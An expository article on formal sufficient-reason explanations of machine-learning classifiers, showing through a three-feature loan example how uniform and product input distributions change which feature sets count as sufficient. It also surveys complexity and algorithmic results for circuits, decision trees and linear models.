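# Input distributions in formal explanation of machine-learning models: how uniform and product assumptions change which explanations count as sufficient

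## Sufficient explanations and the completions they are tested on

A classifier is a function that takes a list of features and returns one of a fixed number of classes. A bank's model, for instance, takes features of a loan application, such as income, employment or home ownership, and returns approval or refusal. In the simplest setting, each feature has finitely many possible values. A formal explanation of a single decision is a set of features with a mathematical guarantee that their values are enough to produce the decision.

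Formal explanations carry a guarantee that better-known methods such as LIME and SHAP lack. Those methods perturb the input, record how the output changes and give each feature a score. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) object that without a guarantee, the features given as the reason for refusing a loan may also fit an application that the same model approves, in which case the explanation gives the applicant no insight into the refusal.

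Whether the set is enough depends on which values the features outside it are allowed to take and how much weight each combination of those values gets.

### A loan decision with three features

A very small classifier is sufficient to show the whole problem. Let x1 = 1 if a loan applicant is employed, x2 = 1 if the applicant has a payslip, and x3 = 1 if the applicant owns a home. The decision is

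f(x1, x2, x3) = 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 means approval. Of the eight possible applications, f refuses three: (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). The decision to explain is the approval of x = (1,1,0), an employed applicant with a payslip and no home.

What follows does not depend on how f is built. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses an almost identical function, with x3 negated, and shows it both as a logic circuit and as a small neural network.

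A completion of a set S of features is any full input that keeps the features in S at their values in x, whatever values the other features take. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for partly specified inputs. The set {x1, x2} has two completions, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The set {x1} has four: (1,0,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The original input x is always a completion.

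### Sufficient reasons

A set S is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if every completion of S gets the same decision as x:

f(z) = f(x) for every input z with z_S = x_S,

where x_S stands for the values of x on the features in S. In the loan example {x1, x2} is a sufficient reason, since an employed applicant with a payslip gets the loan with or without a home. The set {x1} is not, because (1,0,0) is one of its completions and f refuses it. Any set that leaves out x1 or x2 fails in the same way.

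The idea entered machine learning under two other names in 2018. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called these sets prime-implicant explanations, after a notion from Boolean logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at them through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation, and the name "abductive explanation" remains common. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, preferred the term "sufficient reason".

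Darwiche and Hirth also required that a sufficient reason contain nothing superfluous. Arenas and colleagues treat that as a separate property, which is more convenient because an explanation can be small in two ways. It is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is also an explanation, and smallest if no explanation has fewer features.

An admissions classifier that Shih and colleagues worked through shows the difference. It admits a student who has work experience, is a first-time applicant, passed the entrance exam and has a good grade average. Three subset-minimal sets each guarantee the admission:

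- work experience and grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and grades

Only the pair is a smallest explanation, but a smallest explanation need not be unique. Darwiche and Hirth describe an applicant whose admission has two sufficient reasons, each with two features. In the loan example, {x1, x2} is both the only subset-minimal sufficient reason and the smallest.

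Finding a subset-minimal reason is the easier task. The procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues encodes the model as a system of constraints, starts from the full set of features, and tries to drop them one at a time. At each step, a solver searches for a completion of the remaining set that leads to a different decision, and the feature is permanently dropped only if no such completion exists. The result depends on the order in which features are tried. When the team ran the procedure on images of handwritten digits, starting from the top left corner, the explanations consisted mostly of pixels from the bottom of the image. These explanations were correct, but the team conceded that they gave no reasonable hint of why the image had its label.

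### Why people want small explanations

Strict sufficient reasons tend to be large. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. On average, a subset-minimal explanation kept 60.5% of the features, with dataset averages between 28.5% and 86.7%, and for some inputs every feature had to be kept. Smallest explanations, where the solver could find them in time, were only a little shorter. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, they averaged 9.39 features, compared with 11.42 for subset-minimal explanations. On the digit images, the average subset-minimal explanation kept about 64% of the 784 pixels, or roughly 500. Ignatiev and colleagues considered the reduction on the tabular data reasonable, but by 2022 Izza and colleagues were calling size arguably the most visible drawback of the approach.

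The usual argument for small explanations is that human memory is limited. It mainly cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) add in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that people can typically handle only four or five items when the items interact. These numbers do not translate directly into a limit on features, because a single item can combine several parts. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) give an example in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, where nine letters are easier to remember as the initials of three government agencies.

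Experiments give fair evidence that short explanations save time and please readers, but weaker evidence that they prevent mistakes. Lage and colleagues asked people to work with hand-written rules for recommending meals and medicines to imaginary aliens, a setting in which nobody has prior knowledge. They varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and the amount of repetition. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which covers experiments with the same variations, reports that longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on accuracy. In a meeting-scheduling study in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants preferred explanations that cited two people's preferences to longer ones, and the preference was stronger when the longer explanation cited four people than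 when it cited three. None of these experiments used sufficient reasons for a classifier's decision.

### From certainty to probability

Much of an explanation's size comes from requiring every completion to receive the same decision. A single completion with a different decision disqualifies a set of features, however unusual that completion is. Izza and colleagues give an example of a decision tree with three features and an input where fixing the third feature alone preserves the decision on fifteen of sixteen completions. The strict explanation needs a second feature because the remaining completion changes the decision.

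Arenas and colleagues call the strict notion too rigid for practical use because an explanation must hold even in the worst case. The alternative is to tolerate some exceptions. Koriche and colleagues use an invented loan approval to show how this can shorten an explanation. A strict explanation might have to list six conditions: age of the account, citizenship, income, debt ratio, credit history and time in employment. Income and debt ratio alone might be enough if we accept that 2% of the applicants who meet those two conditions get a different decision.

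Wäldchen and colleagues gave the relaxed notion its formal definition in 2019. Choose a threshold δ between 0 and 1. A set S is δ-sufficient for the decision on x if

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

The left-hand side of the formula is the precision of S, which is the share of random completions of S that get the same decision as x. These completions are the inputs that remain after drawing full inputs z at random and discarding those that disagree with x on S. Wäldchen and colleagues use the term "δ-relevant" for a set whose precision reaches the threshold, and Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, call the precision the "same-decision probability". The full set of features always has precision 1, because its only completion is x, and every set passes at δ = 0. Arenas and colleagues let the person who receives the explanation choose δ.

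Subset-minimality is harder to check after this change. Adding a feature to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so to check that a sufficient reason is subset-minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own. Adding a feature can lower precision, however, as a three-feature example from Arenas and colleagues shows. The input is (1,1,1), with decision 1. Five of the eight possible inputs get that decision, and the other three are those that differ from (1,1,1) in exactly one feature. All inputs are equally likely, and δ = 5/8. The full set has precision 1. Removing any one feature lowers the precision to 1/2, which is below the threshold, but removing all three gives a precision of 5/8, so the empty set passes. A search that drops one feature at a time would stop at the full set and miss the empty set.

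### The distribution behind the probability

The formula has a value only once we specify the distribution D from which z is drawn. D can be any distribution over full inputs that gives the observed values x_S a probability above zero. The four kinds that matter most differ in the probability they assign to an applicant such as (1,0,0), who is employed but has neither a payslip nor a home.

| Distribution D | Probability of an input z | Weight on (1,0,0) |
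|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 divided by the number of possible inputs | 1/8, the same as any other application |
| Product | p1(z1) × p2(z2) × p3(z3), with a separate frequency table p for each feature | share of employed applicants × share without a payslip × share without a home |
| General joint | any non-negative numbers that sum to 1 over all inputs | however common such applicants are |
| Empirical | share of the rows in a fixed dataset that equal z | share of rows that describe such an applicant |

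The uniform distribution is a product distribution in which all values of each feature are equally likely. A product distribution can match how often people are employed and how often they have payslips, but it treats the two as independent. A joint distribution can also capture the fact that employed people nearly always have payslips. Conditional completions are drawn from the joint distribution of the data with x_S held fixed, so the free features depend on the fixed ones as they do in the data. The empirical distribution is also a joint distribution, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) stress in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it can represent complicated dependencies between features.

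A product distribution does not have to be estimated from data. Koriche and colleagues use one centred on the input x, in which an application is less likely the more features it has that differ from x. A single parameter controls how fast the probability falls, and setting it to zero makes the distribution uniform.

D also determines which completions are ignored, because only inputs in its support, the set of inputs with probability above zero, affect precision. A domain constraint is a rule about which combinations of feature values can occur, and it shrinks the support. At δ = 1, the formula therefore agrees with the strict definition only if every completion of S is in the support. Otherwise, a set can reach precision 1 even if some completion outside the support would get a different decision.

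The choice of D gets little space in much of the founding work. Wäldchen and colleagues state in a paragraph on notation that they assume independent, uniformly distributed variables throughout. Arenas and colleagues build the same assumption into their definition, which divides the number of completions that keep the decision by the total number of completions. Izza and colleagues also adopt it, although they list the neglect of input distributions among the open problems of formal explanation. The reason they give is that these distributions are not readily available.

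Wang and colleagues instead measured sufficiency under a model of the data distribution, because they wanted a guarantee about realistic inputs. One of their objections to methods that perturb the input was that some perturbed inputs are improbable or even impossible, and that people may not care much how a classifier labels them.

For the approved loan, the set {x1, x2} passes under any distribution and at any threshold, because both of its completions are approved. The set {x1} is half the size, and only one of its completions, (1,0,0), is refused. If D makes employed applicants without payslips or homes common, employment alone falls short of a demanding threshold. If D makes them rare enough, employment alone explains the approval, and the payslip drops out of the explanation although f has not changed.

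## The uniform distribution: every completion counts equally

Under the uniform distribution every full input has the same probability, so precision is a matter of counting. With d yes-or-no features, a set S has 2^(d−|S|) completions, where |S| is the number of features in S, and

precision of S = (number of completions that get the same decision as x) / 2^(d−|S|).

The loan classifier approves an application if (x1 and x2) or x3. It has only eight possible inputs, so we can work out every value for the approval of x = (1,1,0) by hand.

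| Fixed features | Completions | Approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| x1 (employed) | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| x2 (payslip) | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| x3 (no home) | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2, x3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any threshold δ up to 0.625, the smallest δ-sufficient set is empty, because the rule approves five of the eight applications with no features fixed. For δ above 0.625 and up to 0.75, either employment or the payslip alone is enough. Any higher threshold requires both.

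### Why adding a feature can lower precision

Employment alone has a precision of 0.75. If we also fix x3 at 0, meaning the applicant does not own a home, precision falls to 0.5. The rule approves every home owner, so fixing x3 at 0 removes two approvals and leaves one approval and one refusal.

More generally, the precision of S is the average of the precisions obtained by fixing one more feature at its observed value and at the opposite value. Here 0.75 is the average of 0.5 and 1. Adding a feature lowers precision whenever the opposite value would have favoured the decision more. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to precision being a fraction whose numerator and denominator both change with S, so the ratio can rise or fall.

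This undermines the one-at-a-time deletion that finds subset-minimal sufficient reasons. With a threshold below 1, a set that fails can have a subset that passes. Suppose δ = 0.7 and we try x1, x2 and x3 once each, in that order:

- Deleting x1 leaves {x2, x3}, with precision 0.5, so x1 stays.
- Deleting x2 leaves {x1, x3}, with precision 0.5, so x2 stays.
- Deleting x3 leaves {x1, x2}, with precision 1, so x3 goes.

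The pass ends with {x1, x2}, although {x1} alone has a precision of 0.75 and would have been enough. Employment and the payslip each seemed necessary only because x3 was still fixed when we tested them.

A second pass fixes this case by deleting x1, because the payslip alone has precision 0.75, and then stops. A set is called locally minimal if no single feature can be removed from it. Izza and colleagues present the single pass as a way to compute such a set, but the loan example shows that one pass may not be enough. A locally minimal set is also not always subset-minimal. In the example from Arenas and colleagues in the previous section, removing any single feature from the full set gives a set that fails, yet the empty set passes. In the worst case, ruling out a smaller passing subset requires searching through all the subsets.

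Repeated deletion always works for monotone models, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan classifier is monotone. Arenas and colleagues proved that if a δ-sufficient set for a monotone model is not subset-minimal, at least one feature can be removed on its own without losing δ-sufficiency. For an approval, fixing a feature at 0 never raises precision, so all features fixed at 0 can be deleted first. Fixing a feature at 1 never lowers precision, so once only those features remain, a set that fails has no subset that passes, as in the strict case. The method is fast as long as we can count the approved completions quickly.

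### Counting disagreements without dividing

Another remedy is an alternative definition from Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues. It divides μ(S), the number of completions of S that get a different decision from x, by the number of all possible inputs instead of the number of completions of S. The result is the probability that a random input both matches x on S and gets a different decision. Fixing more features can only remove completions, so this probability never rises as S grows, and deleting features one at a time again finds subset-minimal sets.

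However, the new quantity gives little information about the applicants the explanation covers. In the loan example, {x1} and {x1, x3} each have one refused completion, so both score 1/8, although a quarter of the completions are refusals for {x1} and half are for {x1, x3}. The score can also shrink simply because fewer inputs match. With yes-or-no features, fixing any seven leaves 1 input in 128, so every set of seven features scores below 0.01, even if nearly all its completions get the other decision.

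The count μ has a further useful property. For each input z that gets a different decision from x, let A(z) be the set of features on which z and x agree. Then z is a completion of S exactly when S lies inside A(z), so

μ(S) = the number of disagreeing inputs z for which S ⊆ A(z).

Adding a feature i to S removes z from the count if A(z) contains S but not i. A larger S is less likely to lie inside A(z), which leaves less for i to remove. This is true of each disagreeing input's term, so it is also true of their sum. A function whose decreases shrink in this way as the set grows is called supermodular.

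The three refused applications illustrate this. The input (0,0,0) agrees with x only on x3, (1,0,0) agrees on x1 and x3, and (0,1,0) agrees on x2 and x3. Adding x1 to the empty set lowers μ by two, from 3 to 1, but adding x1 to {x2} lowers it by only one, from 1 to 0.

Dividing by the number of completions breaks the pattern, because each added feature halves the denominator. Adding x1 to the empty set lowers the share of refusals from 0.375 to 0.25, while adding it to {x2} lowers the share from 0.25 to 0, so the second drop is now larger. Precision, which is one minus this share, has no fixed pattern either. In the loan example, x1 adds more precision to the larger set, but for the rule "x1 or x2" and the input (1,1), it adds 0.25 to the empty set and nothing to {x2}.

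Bounia and Koriche (2023), in *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, write the error of S in this form, as μ(S) divided by 2^(d−|S|). The denominator is the same for all candidates of a fixed size, so the most precise of them is the one with the smallest μ. Finding the best explanation of a given size is therefore a supermodular minimization problem, even though precision is not supermodular.

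Supermodularity makes it natural to choose features greedily, each time adding the one that removes the most disagreeing inputs. By a standard theorem, the resulting set removes at least 63% as many disagreeing inputs as the best set of the same size. But this guarantee may not give a useful lower bound on precision. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, and so about a million inputs, half of which disagree with x, and that fixing some four features removes all the disagreement. The theorem guarantees only that four greedily chosen features leave at most about 193,000 disagreeing inputs. Since fixing any four features leaves only 65,536 completions in total, the theorem doesn't rule out a precision close to zero.

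### How hard the search is for general classifiers

Wäldchen and colleagues studied how hard it is to determine whether a classifier's decision has a δ-sufficient set with at most k features. They considered classifiers written as Boolean circuits, which combine yes-or-no inputs through "and", "or" and "not". They proved that, for every δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

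The two parts of the name correspond to two parts of the task. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Finding a solution may take far longer, and here it means searching among the possible sets of features. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases satisfy some condition. Checking a single set of features is this kind of problem, because we must determine whether enough of its completions keep the decision. The theorem leaves out δ = 1 because checking a strict sufficient reason requires no such count, since one completion with a different decision refutes it.

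The proof starts from the NP^PP-complete problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be set so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. An explanation can only choose which observed values to keep, so Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the k variables a twin. The observed value is 0 for the original and 1 for the twin, so keeping the original stands for choosing 0 and keeping the twin stands for choosing 1. The other member of the pair still varies and may differ from the one that is kept. When it does, an extra variable makes exactly half of those completions true, so they don't affect whether more than half are true overall. This relies on the uniform distribution, under which the extra variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

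Much of the difficulty of checking a set comes from cases where its precision is extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore studied a version of the problem with a gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of at most k features has a precision of at least δ, and no if every such set has a precision below δ − γ. Either answer is acceptable in between. With this gap, random sampling can replace the exact count. About 2.2/γ² random completions are enough to classify a set correctly with a probability of at least two thirds, and repeating the test can make errors as rare as we like. For γ = 0.05, that is 879 completions, regardless of how many features the model has.

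Sampling lowers the problem's complexity class to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve efficiently with a small chance of error. Finding the smallest set remains hard, even approximately. Returning all d features is always correct, and gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, even with the gap. For 10,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 4,000.

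This proof builds a classifier whose smallest explanation is either short or very long. The classifier outputs yes if a given formula is true or if every one of a long list of extra variables equals 1. The observed input consists entirely of ones. If some setting makes the formula true, fixing a fairly small set of features almost surely produces that setting. This works because the classifier computes each variable of the formula as the "and" of many copies, so fixing all the copies gives 1, while leaving them random gives 0 nearly every time. If no setting makes the formula true, only the long list can produce a yes, and an explanation must fix nearly all of it. An algorithm that could reliably distinguish short explanations from long ones would therefore decide whether the formula can be true, which is the classic NP-complete problem. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural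 Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler version of the proof without the gap between short and long explanations.

These are worst-case results about specially built circuits, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people routinely solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. In companion work, Macdonald and colleagues propose a practical heuristic for neural networks. It gives each input feature a score between 0 and 1 instead of putting it in or out of the set, and it passes approximate means and variances through the network layer by layer instead of sampling. On two image datasets it outperformed established methods, especially for sparse explanations, but it is not guaranteed to find a small set.

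### Decision trees make counting easy

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a decision. Every input follows exactly one path, so we can count the completions on each path separately and add the results. Izza and colleagues (in the 2022 paper) compute the number for a path by multiplying one factor per feature:

- a fixed feature contributes 0 if the path excludes its observed value, and 1 otherwise
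- a free feature that the path tests contributes the number of values that the path allows
- a free feature that the path does not test contributes the number of all its possible values

One possible tree for the loan rule first checks whether the applicant owns a home and approves every owner. It refuses non-owners who are unemployed and checks the rest for a payslip. Here is the count with only x1 fixed.

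| Path | x1 | x2 | x3 | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home: approved | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| no home, not employed: refused | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| no home, employed, no payslip: refused | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no home, employed, payslip: approved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four completions are approvals, which gives 0.75 again. The same method produces the 15/16 in the previous section's example from Izza and colleagues. With the third feature fixed, three paths lead to the original decision and have 3, 3 and 9 completions, while two lead to the other decision and have 1 and 0. With nothing fixed, the precision is 21/32.

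The count takes polynomial time in the size of the tree, so deleting features one at a time and checking each resulting set is fast. Izza and colleagues found in experiments that the final sets were nearly always subset-minimal (99.8% for decision trees). Because of non-monotonicity, the method doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal set, but this seems to matter little on trees learned from data, at least for people who don't need the smallest set.

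Arenas and colleagues proved that, for every fixed δ, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient set for decision trees unless P = NP. More surprisingly, they proved the same for subset-minimal sets when δ is part of the input and may be less than 1. When δ = 1, a simple deletion procedure finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time. They left open whether subset-minimal sets are also hard to find for a single fixed δ, such as 0.95.

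Their proof uses the fact that erasing values can help. It starts with a logical formula made of short clauses and a partial assignment of values to its variables. Arenas and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether we can erase some of those values without lowering the expected number of clauses that a random completion satisfies. They then build a tree in which precision equals this expected number divided by the total number of clauses. Precision is easy to compute on the tree, so the difficulty lies in choosing which values to erase.

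Even an approximately smallest set is hard to find in the worst case. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish trees with a very small and very precise explanation from trees where even mildly precise explanations need almost all the features. Koriche and Bounia (2026) note in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* that the d^(1−α) barrier to approximation applies to both decision trees and neural networks.

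For some trees, a smallest δ-sufficient set can be found in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues count, for each node, the features that the tree tests both below that node and elsewhere, and call the largest count the tree's split number. If the split number stays below a fixed constant, an algorithm can do this by working from the leaves upwards. The loan tree tests each feature at only one node, so its split number is 0. For monotone trees, subset-minimal sets can be computed quickly, for the reason given above, but finding a smallest set remains hard even at δ = 1.

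For other trees, both groups translate the search into constraints and use a general-purpose solver. Arenas and colleagues report that this works on practical instances. The threshold increases the number of clauses needed. For a tree with |T| nodes, n features and a size limit k, the strict version needs on the order of nk + |T| clauses, and the probabilistic version needs up to about n²|T| + nk.

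### What the hardness results assume

The circuit problem has been proved unconditionally to be NP^PP-complete. Concluding that it has no fast algorithm requires an unproved assumption, and P ≠ NP is enough. The approximation barrier and the results on trees also depend on P ≠ NP, which is still an open question.

The search can remain slow even when we want only three or four features from a model with thousands. Trying every set of k features out of d takes roughly d^k checks. In a much better algorithm, the running time would grow explosively only with k, and as a fixed power of d. Koriche and Bounia report that the problem is W[2]-hard in k, even for strict explanations of monotone neural networks, which makes such an algorithm unlikely. Arenas and colleagues note that the same hardness follows for decision trees.

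"Unlikely" here depends on the conjecture that no W[2]-hard problem has an algorithm of that kind. This conjecture follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, but that hypothesis is false. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The conjecture about W[2] may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports it. The results that rest on P ≠ NP do not depend on the hypothesis.

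### An algorithm that only queries the model

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoided these barriers by seeking a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm submits inputs to the model, observes only its decisions, and returns a set of features whose precision is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error the user will tolerate.

The algorithm builds the set greedily, but it does not choose the feature that raises precision most. Blanc and colleagues show how that more obvious choice, which the earlier Anchors method makes, can fail. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when one of two particular features equals 1 and the other equals 0. Fixing either of them alone leaves precision at 1/2, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. Because all the features tie, a search guided by precision may add every irrelevant one first.

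Blanc and colleagues instead use noise sensitivity, the chance that a decision changes when we redraw each feature of a random input with a small probability. At each step, their algorithm fixes the feature that most reduces this chance on average. In the two-feature example, with a redrawing probability of 10%, the decision changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing either relevant feature lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant feature has no effect. After a set number of steps, the algorithm samples completions to check that the precision is high enough, and reports failure if it is not.

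In effect, the algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the whole model. The full tree may be far too large to build, but explaining one input requires only that path.

The algorithm may fail on a small fraction of inputs, and it does not guarantee the smallest set for a given input. The bound on size depends on the size of the smallest strict sufficient reason, averaged over all inputs, so an input with an unusually short explanation may get a long one. The bound is also loose, growing with the sixth power of that average if we follow the steps of the proof. An average of three features gives 729, before constants and the terms that depend on the error rates. The theorem establishes that the size need not grow with the number of features, but it does not guarantee explanations short enough for people to read.

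The first concession matters because the fraction of failures is also measured under the uniform distribution. If realistic inputs make up a tiny part of all possible inputs, the algorithm could fail on every realistic input and still satisfy the theorem. Blanc and colleagues name their assumptions about features and distribution as the main limitation. A follow-up, *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), calls the reliance on the uniform distribution a significant shortcoming even for users who accept both kinds of error.

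### Why authors choose the uniform distribution

The uniform distribution is a good choice for a hardness proof because any method that handles all distributions must handle this one. If the uniform case is hard, the general problem is hard too. Arenas and colleagues use this argument to extend their results. Macdonald and colleagues follow the same logic, defining their explanations for any distribution and using the uniform one only for the complexity analysis. The argument does not show that the problem is hard under each individual distribution. For example, precision may be easy to compute under a distribution concentrated on a few inputs, even for models where the uniform count is intractable.

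An algorithm's speed under the uniform distribution, however, does not guarantee speed under other distributions. Blanc and colleagues assume uniform inputs because the analysis of the tree-learning method they build on works only for yes-or-no features and uniform inputs. They do not believe this restriction is necessary, and other parts of their proof already hold more generally. Path counting depends less on the uniform assumption. Izza and colleagues (2021) set the probabilities of 0 and 1 to one half each, but write them as separate symbols so that a reader can substitute other frequencies.

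Another reason to use the uniform distribution, which Izza and colleagues gave in 2022, is that the real distribution of inputs is often not available. The uniform distribution requires no data, and anyone with access to the model and the list of possible feature values can reproduce the precision. In 2026, Koriche and Bounia still list it among the common choices for explaining single decisions, along with distributions centred on the input.

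None of these papers argues that real inputs are uniformly distributed. In the loan example, the refused application (1,0,0) makes up a quarter of the completions of {x1}, however rare such applicants are among the bank's customers, so employment alone does not reach a threshold of 0.8.

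## Product distributions: real frequencies without correlations

A bank usually knows what share of its applicants have a job, a payslip or a home. A product distribution needs only these shares, called marginals, because it multiplies them as if the features were independent. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, say that product distributions are easy to compute with and flexible enough for practical use.

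Computation is easy because fixing the features in S leaves the distribution of the others unchanged:

Pr(z | z_S = x_S) = the product of the frequencies of the values z_i, over the features i outside S.

Under a product distribution, the factors for the features in S cancel when we divide by the probability that z_S = x_S, so fixing those features doesn't change the distribution of the others. In the loan example, this means employed applicants own homes as often as everyone else. To draw a completion, we copy the fixed values and sample each remaining feature independently with its own probability. With a general joint distribution, we may have to draw full inputs and discard those that disagree with x on S. If one input in a thousand agrees, a thousand draws give one completion on average.

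With a product distribution every draw counts, so estimating a precision takes no more completions than under the uniform distribution, whatever the marginals.

### The loan decision with real frequencies

Suppose that 80% of applicants are employed (x1), 80% have a payslip (x2) and 50% own a home (x3). The classifier still approves an application if (x1 and x2) or x3, and we want to explain the approval of (1,1,0). If we fix x1 = 1, half the completions have x3 = 1 and are approved. Of the other half, 80% have x2 = 1 and are also approved, so the precision is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

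| Fixed features | Uniform precision | Precision with frequencies 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.82 |
| x1 (employed) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| x2 (payslip) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| x3 (no home) | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| x1, x3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| x2, x3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.9, the smallest explanation drops from two features to one, although the model is the same. Adding a feature can still lower precision. For example, fixing x3 as well as x1 lowers precision from 0.9 to 0.8.

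Employment and the payslip are interchangeable here only because they are equally common. If 90% of applicants were employed and 60% had a payslip, employment alone would have a precision of 0.8 and the payslip alone 0.95. The payslip, the rarer feature, would then be the only one-feature explanation at δ = 0.9.

### Common values need no mention

The effect is larger when a decision depends on many features. Suppose a model approves an application only if it passes all 20 checks, and this application does. If each check has a pass rate of p and we fix k of them, the precision is p^(20−k), because the remaining 20 − k checks must all pass by chance.

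| Pass rate p | Checks needed at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (uniform) | 20 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.98 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 15 |
| 0.995 | 10 |
| 0.998 | 0 |

Under the uniform distribution, leaving out one check halves the precision. If each check is instead passed independently with probability p = 0.99, we can leave out five, since 0.99^5 is about 0.951. At p = 0.998, nearly everyone passes every check, so the empty set is a sufficient explanation.

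Pass rates usually differ between checks, and then the best explanation lists the checks that applicants fail most often. If 18 of the 20 checks have a pass rate of 0.999 and the other two have a pass rate of 0.6, fixing those two gives a precision of 0.98. The explanation then contains only the two features that distinguish this applicant from others, instead of all 20.

Real frequencies can also make an explanation longer. For example, an application might fail the first check and pass the other 19. Under the uniform distribution, a random application fails at least one check with a probability of about 0.999999, so the empty set already explains the refusal, and the explanation omits the failed check, which the applicant needs to know. With pass rates of 0.99, the empty set has a precision of only 0.18, while the failed check alone has a precision of 1.

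### From counting completions to adding probabilities

Path counting on decision trees needs only a small change. A free feature that the path tests contributes the total frequency of the values the path allows, instead of their number. A free feature that the path does not test contributes 1, and fixed features still contribute 0 or 1. In the loan tree with employment fixed, the two approving paths have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 0.9.

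The same change can make a good explanation fail. In the tree from Izza and colleagues, fixing the third feature preserves the decision on 15 of 16 completions. The exception occurs when the other two features each take one particular value out of four. If each of those values occurs half the time, the precision falls from 0.94 to 0.75, below the threshold of 0.93 in their example.

The method also extends beyond trees. Arenas and colleagues (2021) study circuits in which the inputs to an "and" never share a feature and the inputs to an "or" are never true together. Under a product distribution, the inputs to each "and" are therefore independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. We can add the probabilities at each "or" because its inputs are mutually exclusive, and so compute the precision of a set in one pass through the circuit. SHAP scores are weighted averages of differences between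 such probabilities, and Arenas and colleagues prove that they can also be computed in polynomial time for these circuits under any product distribution. If we drop either condition on the circuits, computing SHAP scores becomes intractable in general, even under the uniform distribution.

Any method that computes uniform precision for general circuits can also handle product distributions, using a somewhat larger circuit, because a group of fair bits can simulate a biased feature. For example, the "or" of two fair bits equals 1 three quarters of the time. For other frequencies, we can read 20 fair bits as a binary number and set the feature to 1 if the number is below a cutoff. With 20 such features, rounding the frequencies changes the precision by at most about 0.00001.

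A problem that is hard under the uniform distribution is also hard under product distributions in general, because the uniform distribution is one of them. Requiring every feature to have the same bias does not remove the hardness, since biased features can be combined to approximate a fair bit. For example, when each of 20 features independently equals 1 with probability 0.8, the probability that the number of ones is odd is within 0.00002 of one half.

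This translation preserves precision but not necessarily the size of explanations. For example, if a feature is the "or" of two bits with observed values 1 and 0, fixing the first bit is enough to fix the feature, but fixing the second is not. A proof about smallest explanations has to rule out such shortcuts. The translation can also turn a simple kind of model into a more complicated one, which matters for linear models.

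### Linear models

A linear model gives each feature a weight and outputs 1 if the weights of the features that equal 1 add up to at least a threshold. The loan classifier is a linear model with weights 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) give each feature a score equal in size to its weight, positive if the observed value helps the decision and negative if it hurts. For the approval of (1,1,0), the scores are 1, 1 and −2, since having no home counts against the applicant.

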